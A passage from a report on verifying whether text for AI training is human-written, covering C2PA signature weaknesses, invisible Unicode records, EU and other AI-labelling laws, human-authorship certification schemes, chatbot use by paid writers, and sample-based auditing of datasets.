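*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis, argues that the C2PA standard fails to provide even its two narrow guarantees, which are to reveal tampering with the record and with the protected parts of the file. In one case, Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one program for checking C2PA records still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

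They trace the Nikon problem to the specification, which makes checking for revoked certificates optional. They also find that an attacker can replace a record's trusted timestamp without detection. Some records fail the check even though the file hasn't changed. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, partly because certificates expire.

C2PA says a timestamp, which can be added later, keeps a record valid after its certificate expires, but this helps only if somebody adds one in time. Version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of the suggestions from Golaszewski and colleagues, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Although their examples are all images, the weaknesses in certificates and timestamps would also affect signed text, which uses the same mechanisms.

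### Where to put a record in plain text

An image file has room for a record alongside the picture, but a plain text file contains only characters. Young and colleagues say that signed metadata works for text only in formats with a place to put it, such as Office documents and PDFs. C2PA has since tried to go further. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers the three methods in version 2.4:

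| Method | Where the record goes | What happens when someone copies one paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The page's hidden header, or a link there | The record stays behind |
| Comment block | A comment in computer code, or lines at the top of a document | The record usually stays behind |
| Invisible characters | The end of the text | The record survives only if the copy includes the end |

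The third method relies on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode has 256 "variation selectors", invisible characters that normally set which version of the preceding character is displayed. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can turn each byte of a record into one selector. In the usual encoding of web text, a selector takes three or four bytes, so the record grows to nearly four times its original size. A record of 5,000 bytes would become about 19,700, more than three times the size of a typical 1,000-word article.

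Encypher, which wrote the text specification and sells related services, says these characters survive copying and pasting. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, the Unicode specialists Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules, though they concede that it is unlikely to interfere much with searching or displaying text.

The invisible record may survive when someone copies and pastes the article, but its hash no longer matches if they correct a typing error. Corpus builders make much larger changes when they extract the main text from a page, discard the header and, often, clean up unusual characters. They would have to check the record on the original page and save the result separately. CORTEX found that several well-known pipelines don't even keep a page's publication date.

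A publisher can also store the record outside the document. C2PA suggests an external repository for formats that can't hold the record themselves. This avoids the invisible characters, but a builder needs a way to find the right record from the text alone.

### Records for whole datasets

Companies often buy or download millions of documents at once, so a record for an entire dataset may be more practical than one for each document. The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards for such records in 2024. They have fields for where a dataset came from, how and when someone compiled it, and what the licence allows. A seller can fill in these fields honestly without noticing that the dataset contains chatbot text.

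Licence records suggest that even simple metadata is hard to keep accurate. The Data Provenance Initiative, the research group behind *Consent in Crisis*, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing, and the error rate was above 50%. The group could often correct a licence record by going back to the dataset's original creators. Authorship records are harder to correct, because the creators may never have known which documents people wrote.

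Provenance information also disappears as people combine and republish datasets. If each compiler has an 80% chance of keeping a field, about 33% of records still have it after five compilers (0.8^5).

### Europe's marking rules

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, unlike a voluntary standard. Two rules in Article 50 apply to text, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain them in detail.

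Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets separate duties for providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own names, and deployers, the organisations that use those systems. Providers must mark synthetic text in a way that machines can read and detect. Deployers must tell readers when a model has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on "matters of public interest". The fine for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*.

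The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but existing systems got a short delay on marking. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives their deadline as 2 December 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the delay is part of Regulation 2026/1744, which the EU published on 24 July. Most chatbots already in use therefore came under the marking rule only in December, which is too recent for useful evidence on compliance.

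Both rules have large exceptions. A provider need not mark the output of a tool that helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the text. This should leave much lightly AI-edited text unmarked, which may suit a corpus builder who mainly wants the author's facts. A deployer need not label an article if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures for this. A newspaper could therefore publish a chatbot's weather report without a visible label once an editor has checked it.

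Platforms that only distribute other people's text aren't deployers, and neither are people using AI for private, non-professional purposes. Suppose a kettle shop pastes a chatbot's descaling guide into its website. The guide probably isn't a matter of public interest, so the shop doesn't have to label it. The chatbot's provider still had to mark the text, but pasting would probably strip any metadata, so a crawler could then identify the text only by a watermark.

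The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes itself as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. It generally asks providers for both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Watermark tests do worse on short texts, as Young and colleagues note, so a crawler could still miss a pasted paragraph or two.

IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, describes other commitments that would help a corpus builder. Companies that sign must offer a free way to detect their marks, and their terms must forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata. By 2 February 2027 they must also have a shared system for telling people which company's detector to use.

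Without that shared system, a builder would have to run every company's test on every page. If each of 50 tests wrongly flagged one human page in 10,000, together they would flag about one in 200.

By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list. The Act still applies to non-signatories that offer their systems in the EU, but they have to show compliance in some other way. Very few large newspapers had signed the part for deployers, and the news sites on the list were mostly Lithuanian and Greek.

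Signatories to the code make a promise that current technology may not allow them to keep. The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, and IPTC says no existing method meets all four requirements. Constable and Hadley expected Microsoft to argue during the drafting that plain text should be entirely exempt from enforcement.

### Disclosure rules elsewhere

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add a visible notice at the beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle of a text, and to put a hidden label in the metadata of files. If a user asks for text without the visible notice, the service may supply it but must tell the user that they are then responsible for labelling it, and must keep a log. Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and warn readers about suspected synthetic content, whereas EU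 law only encourages platforms to preserve marks.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it would do little for a text corpus even if every company complied. Legislators moved its start date to 2 August 2026.

Other laws require developers to describe their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of what they trained on, including the largest web domains they scraped. The official template covers synthetic data that a developer made for training, but a chatbot-written page that a crawler collected would count as web data. A second California law, AB 2013, has required developers since January 2026 to post a summary that includes whether they used synthetic data. A reader could not learn from either summary what share of the scraped text people wrote.

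| Rule | Does it cover text? | Who must act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU marking rule | Yes | Providers of AI systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU labelling rule | Only on matters of public interest | Organisations that use AI | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU training summary | Yes, as training data | Developers of general-purpose models | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
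| China's labelling measures | Yes | AI services, platforms and users | Set by other Chinese laws |
| California AI Transparency Act | No | AI providers with over a million monthly users | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| California AB 2013 | Yes, as training data | Developers of generative AI | None in the law itself |

### Do labels change what people earn?

Human writers gain from a label only if it affects who gets paid. According to Cao, YouTube says disclosing AI use doesn't reduce a video's reach or its ability to earn money, and Spotify says it doesn't rank music lower because of responsible disclosure. Cao argues from this evidence that labels leave the existing system of rewards largely unchanged.

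These statements describe the companies' rules for video and music, which may not apply to writing, and they don't measure what audiences do. If a label led a fifth of viewers to skip a video, its maker would lose a fifth of any income paid per view. A platform that promotes popular videos might then show it to fewer people, even without a rule against AI. Among self-published novels on Amazon, synthetic books made up a smaller share of sales than of the catalogue, although none of the sampled books had a label. A label might widen that gap, but we can't tell from the sales figures by how much.

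If creators lose nothing by disclosing their use of AI, they have little reason to lie, and a corpus builder can learn a lot from their labels. If platforms paid less for disclosed AI work, human writers would benefit, but more people would hide their use of AI. Platforms would then need a good detector or an audit to keep the labels accurate.

### Signatures and marks compared with coins

The five questions drawn from coins and banknotes give signed records and legal marks rather different results.

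Checking a signature takes very little computing time. If each check takes a thousandth of a second, one processor core could check a billion pages in under twelve days. Running Pangram's detector on a similar number would cost about $376 million at its standard price. Checking for revoked certificates takes longer, because the software has to contact the authority that issued them. A signature check identifies who signed the page, so it helps most when a buyer already trusts the publisher.

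A publisher's signature, like a hallmark, goes on the good item, so a cheat has to forge it or obtain a certificate. Europe's marks go on synthetic text, so a cheat only has to remove them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots and most ways of uploading a file strip C2PA records. Young and colleagues warn of the reverse attack, which makes authentic media look synthetic, and a site owner who wanted to keep crawlers away might mark human text as AI-generated.

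Liability is the weakest part of both schemes. An AI company can face a large fine if it fails to mark its output, but Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* says it could be hard to establish who is responsible after someone else removes the mark from a deepfake. Article 50 also has no general penalty for passing off synthetic text as human. If the kettle shop signed its chatbot-written guide and credited it to an employee, a buyer would have to rely on a contract or consumer law.

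C2PA has no close equivalent of the Trial of the Pyx, in which goldsmiths melted coins to test them. C2PA runs a conformance programme that it says allows for third-party testing, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification depends largely on companies' own reports, with no examination of how a product works or of its source code.

A C2PA record identifies someone the buyer can complain to but, unlike a banknote under the Suffolk system, gives no right to a refund. It would be more useful alongside a contract in which the seller promised human text and agreed to compensate the buyer for any breach, because the signature would show which file the seller had delivered.

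## Datasets certified or dated as human

A contract that promises human text is worth more if the buyer can check the promise. A seller might show that the text is older than ChatGPT, have its author sign a declaration, or hire people to write under supervision.

### Text from before ChatGPT

People often compare old text to old steel. Nuclear tests after 1945 spread fallout through the air, and some of it ended up in newly made steel, as Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models* explains. A Geiger counter built from that steel would have detected radiation from its own casing, so scavengers stripped shipwrecks for metal made before the war.

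Text from before late 2022 is almost all human-written because few people were publishing synthetic text yet. Pangram's commercial detector flagged almost none of the older web pages that Visokay and colleagues tested.

The buyer needs a date that the seller can't change. Anyone can easily alter a file's date stamp, as Burden, Chiodo and colleagues point out in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*. A seller could put a 2019 date on a page that a chatbot produced yesterday, but couldn't add the page to a snapshot that Common Crawl published in 2019.

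Old text goes out of date in a way that steel salvaged from old shipwrecks does not. Ilia Shumailov told Scientific American that nobody could predict today's news from the news of the past century, because technology and vocabulary have changed too much. He also doubted that archives hold enough text for ever larger models. However, model builders can copy archived text without using it up, unlike the steel.

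An old archive of human text can help a model retain what it has learned. In the experiment with children's stories, keeping the original corpus was enough to prevent collapse, even though everything added later was synthetic. A developer could keep text from before 2022 for the same purpose, but would need another source for anything newer, such as software released in 2025.

Burden and colleagues suggest that text from 2024 might still be clean enough to use, and that future tools may be able to remove the fairly crude synthetic text it contains. Their view of 2024 text looks optimistic for new pages, since by Graphite's count nearly half of new English articles were mostly AI-generated by the end of that year. Removing the synthetic text later is more plausible, because the best detectors already catch nearly all fully synthetic English.

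### Signed declarations

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, lets authors put a "Human Authored" mark on their books. It tested the scheme with members from January 2025 and opened it in March 2026 to anyone whose book is published in the United States. The *Human Authored FAQ* allows only a trivial amount of AI-generated text in a certified book. It permits spelling corrections but does not let authors have a model rewrite whole sentences.

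Authors sign a licence agreement promising that their book qualifies. Non-members also pay $10 per title and prove their identity to an outside company. Each book gets a number in a public database. The Authors Guild limits each author to ten titles a year unless it gives special permission for more.

The Guild does not check manuscripts. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, told Publishers Weekly (2026) that no reliable detection method exists, and that the fee and paperwork are enough to deter scammers, who seldom "put a lot of effort into things". That is probably true of someone uploading hundreds of synthetic books, but less convincing for a novelist who has a model draft ten books a year, since the limit would allow all ten and the fees would total $100.

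The Guild can act on a false declaration only if someone notices it. It can then treat the declaration as a breach of the licence and a trademark infringement, and the author may have to pay substantial damages. These sanctions are stronger than those of another pledge scheme, described in Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, which would remove an author who knowingly used generative AI from its list and require them to take down the seal.

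Similar schemes have followed in other countries. In Britain, authors sign a declaration, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026) reports how many have joined. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the newest scheme, in which authors make a legal declaration based on their knowledge of how they wrote the book. Books by People, a British company, certifies publishers instead of individual titles (Publishers Weekly, 2025).

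| Scheme | Who can join | What it checks | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Authors of books published in the US | Identity | Over 3,000 authors and 5,000 titles by March 2026 |
| Society of Authors, UK | Members, for books from 2020 onwards | Relies on a signed declaration | Over 1,400 authors and 2,000 books by September 2026 |
| Writers' Union of Canada | Members, for books from 2020 onwards with one author | Relies on a legal declaration | Launched in November 2026 |
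| Books by People | Publishers | Sample titles and editorial practice | Four founding publishers in October 2025 |

Books by People comes closest to the Trial of the Pyx because an outsider examines samples. It rejected automated detectors as too easy to fool and too error-prone.

That objection is weaker now that the best detectors make few mistakes on English text that is entirely human or entirely synthetic. At Pangram's standard price, checking a 100,000-word book would cost $50, five times the Guild's fee, but checking 5,000 words would cost $2.50. Detectors would be much less useful for judging whether a model's edits exceeded the trivial amount the Guild allows, because their results differ most on mixed text.

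A mistake could also harm an author. Publishers have already cancelled several books that appeared to contain AI-generated text, according to the Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers*. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of books, it would wrongly flag about 50 of the first 5,000 certified titles. The publishing commentator Jane Friedman worries about authors accusing rivals they dislike, and expects the mark to lose its value quickly.

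In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), one of the Canadian scheme's organisers complains that its critics mostly want absolute proof. A reader choosing a novel can reasonably do without such proof, since a mistake costs the price of a book, but a company paying a premium for thousands of books has more reason to insist on a check.

So far these schemes cover very little text. At last count, the American and British schemes had certified a little over 7,000 titles between them. At 130,000 tokens each, that is about 0.9 billion tokens, or 0.006% of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. A certificate doesn't give an AI company the right to train on the book, and authors who want a certificate may be among the least willing to sell that right. But Created by Humans, launched in 2024, offers authors both self-verification and collective licensing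 to AI companies, according to Publishers Weekly.

### Paid writers who used chatbots

A buyer who hires writers directly can give them instructions, record how they work and refuse to pay for synthetic text, but some writers use chatbots anyway.

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, $1 each to summarise medical abstracts. Forty-four workers submitted 46 different summaries. A detector trained on older human summaries and on ChatGPT's versions classified 33% to 46% of the new ones as synthetic, depending on the threshold. Sampling error widens that range to between 20% and 61%.

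The researchers also recorded keystrokes. The detector classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting, which suggests that it wasn't flagging people at random. But pasting alone was weak evidence that a summary was synthetic, because many workers had pasted parts of the original abstract. A keystroke record also can't rule out that a worker retyped synthetic text from a phone.

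Later that summer, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tried to stop workers from using language models. They gave the same kind of task to 720 workers on Prolific, a similar marketplace aimed at researchers. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% of summaries were synthetic. When they told workers not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying, the estimate fell to 15.9%.

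Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a language model was little help. Strict tests, such as an impossibly fast finish, caught 31 who had, and only 11 of them admitted it. Blocking copy and paste also removed a useful sign of model use.

Summaries that the detector classified as synthetic were more alike than those it classified as human, and they kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords (40% compared with 31%). A buyer who judged only quality, by rejecting the summaries with the fewest keywords, would therefore have removed more human text than synthetic text, along with some of the variety that human text is supposed to provide.

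Those experiments are more than three years old and used a task that chatbots do well, but newer evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found significantly more AI-generated answers in surveys from after 2022 than in earlier ones. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had paid people online for written answers, 44 had noticed workers using language models.

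That 44% is a share of researchers, so it doesn't measure how much of their data was synthetic. Most of the 44 excluded the suspect answers, but six kept at least some without any label or special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey, though nobody had told them not to.

AI companies' suppliers also have trouble keeping AI out of work meant to be done by people. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors who write, rate or review material for OpenAI's models. One said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them.

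Mercor has more control over its workers than most buyers have over theirs. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 describes a writer who had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software before starting. These measures probably deter some people, and the dismissals show that reviewers catch others, but Cox doesn't report how many go undetected.

Reviewers on the OpenAI projects are not allowed to use detectors, because the instructions describe them as unreliable, so they look for repetitive words, suspicious punctuation and very fast work. People are generally much worse than good detectors at recognising synthetic text, so this rule may let a lot of it through. But reviewers may do better than most people because they see many examples of each contractor's work.

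Human ratings aren't necessarily careful, either, and can be worse than useless. Another contractor told Cox about choosing chatbot answers at random, or deliberately picking the worst one, to sabotage the training.

Writing collected under supervision can be free of detectable AI text. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) collected 456 written comments from people paid about $12 an hour on Prolific, and Pangram's detector classified all of them as human. Prolific screens out automated accounts, and the study timed its participants. It didn't compare these conditions with looser ones, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

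In *Proof of Humanity*, Barros (2025) suggests that phone companies certify content as human, using SIM cards and internet traffic patterns. The proposal is untested, and it has the same weakness as keystroke records, because a real subscriber could still send a chatbot's words.

### Openly licensed text

A few large corpora record the source and terms of use of each part. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes one made of public-domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. The paper's models, trained on this corpus, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with a similar amount of computing and partly on unlicensed text. Newer models trained on much more data did better.

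*Common Corpus*, by Langlais and colleagues (2025), describes another such dataset, which includes many old books and newspapers in several languages. Much of this material is old enough that humans certainly wrote it, but it has the usual drawback of old text and also contains scanning errors. The French company Pleias has trained small models on the dataset, but these are weaker evidence of how a large model would perform.

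These corpora were built to solve a copyright problem, and a clear licence doesn't prove that a human wrote the text. A blog owner can release a chatbot's article under an open licence as easily as their own. Purely synthetic text may not need a licence in the United States. The Authors Guild notes that applicants for copyright there have to exclude any significant amount of it. A corpus builder who accepts everything that is free to use could include more synthetic text than one who buys books.

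Documentation makes checking easier. If a corpus lists its sources and their dates, a builder can accept nineteenth-century newspapers without further tests and spend the money on checking recent web pages.

### How to audit a purchase

Suppose a company buys a million documents and checks 300 chosen at random. If 1% of the million were synthetic, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one synthetic document. So if the company finds none, it can be 95% confident that the synthetic share is below about 1%, which still allows for up to about 10,000 synthetic documents. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000.

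If a check of 300 documents finds no synthetic text, the upper limit on the synthetic share is 1% only if the check catches every synthetic document. If it catches only a share s of them, the limit rises to roughly 1% ÷ s. That gives 1.4% for Open Pangram, which caught 72%, and 2.9% for texts written jointly by people and models, of which Binoculars caught 34%. Likewise, finding none among the 456 comments on Prolific puts the limit at about 0.7% for a perfect detector, and higher for a real one working on short texts.

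Auditing a sample is cheap. At Pangram's standard price, checking 300 documents of average length costs about $113, compared with $376,000 for all one million. The buyer should choose the sample, because a seller has an incentive to submit its best work.

The buyer and seller also have to agree in the contract what happens if the check finds synthetic text. Rejecting the whole purchase over a single synthetic document would be harsh, because a sample of 300 documents has a 45% chance of including at least one even when only 0.2% of the set is synthetic. A refund that rises with the number found would be fairer.

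Auditing can also change how writers behave. Imagine a writer on $45 an hour, the starting rate in a copywriting advertisement that 爱范儿 mentions, who can save an hour by having a chatbot do the job. If the company checks one job in 20 and the check never misses, the chance of getting caught is 5%. Cheating pays unless the expected penalty is larger than the saving:

5% × penalty > $45, so the penalty must exceed $900.

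Refusing to pay for the job would cost the cheat only $45, or $2.25 on average. If the check catches 72% of synthetic text, the chance of getting caught falls to 3.6% and the penalty has to exceed $1,250. (Some writers would be honest without any penalty, of course.)

Dismissal can serve as the penalty only if the job is worth keeping. The writer 爱范儿 interviewed was two days into a project when it stopped, and the company cancelled it soon afterwards. At $45 an hour, two eight-hour days pay $720, which is less than the penalty needed. If a company offered steadier work, writers would lose more by being dismissed, and the company might not have to check so often.

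Large penalties are hard to justify if the check makes mistakes, because an honest writer fined $900 would lose 20 hours' pay. The company could reduce that risk by using a second detector and looking at the writer's drafts before imposing a fine. This would add to the cost of each accusation but not of the routine checks.

### A right of access to human data

If old human text becomes essential, companies that already hold a lot of it will have an advantage over newcomers. Burden and colleagues are especially concerned about email, messaging and grammar-checking services, which collected huge amounts of private writing before 2022. Popular chatbots add to this advantage, because their users keep supplying new text and ratings that newcomers can't get.

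European competition law offers some help, but a newcomer would have to prove that the data holder dominates a market and has abused that position by refusing access. Such cases take years. Germany introduced a data access rule in 2021, but it hasn't yet proved effective.

Burden and colleagues therefore propose a right of access. The law would require companies with large uncontaminated datasets to share them with anyone who can show a need, for compensation based on reasonable costs. A trusted body, possibly an international organisation, would store text from before 2022 and keep adding anything it could verify as human. Developers would pay royalties into a fund, and some of that money might go to the main contributors. Non-commercial researchers might pay nothing.

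The proposal is less necessary for the open web, because anyone can already download Common Crawl's old snapshots for free. Newcomers mainly lack access to private and licensed text. At the $5,000 per title in the HarperCollins offer, 10,000 books would cost $50 million, which a large company can afford and a small one probably can't.

Private text is also the most harmful to share. People wrote those emails to friends and colleagues, and few would expect a stranger to train a model on them. One partial solution in the proposal is federated learning, which trains a model on data where it is stored, so the developer never receives a copy. This reduces the risk, but the model can still memorise and repeat parts of the text.

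Burden and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of human writing would be a tempting target. Unlike low-background steel on the seabed, it could do harm if hackers leaked or deliberately contaminated it. The organisation in charge would also need funding to stay secure and politically independent for decades.

The need for a legal right depends on how much contamination harms new models. The proposal rests on the risk of model collapse and on the principle of taking precautions before harm is certain. Experiments that kept the original data found much less damage than those that replaced it, so newcomers with access to old web snapshots may manage better than the proposal assumes. They could still lack rare content that exists only in private collections.

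Payment based on cost is easier to defend for old text than for new. The supply of text written in 2019 is fixed, so a low price doesn't reduce it. But a company that hires reporters or supervised writers next year needs to recover what it spends on them, including on work it rejects. If rivals could demand the text at a price that left out those costs, the company would have little reason to commission it.
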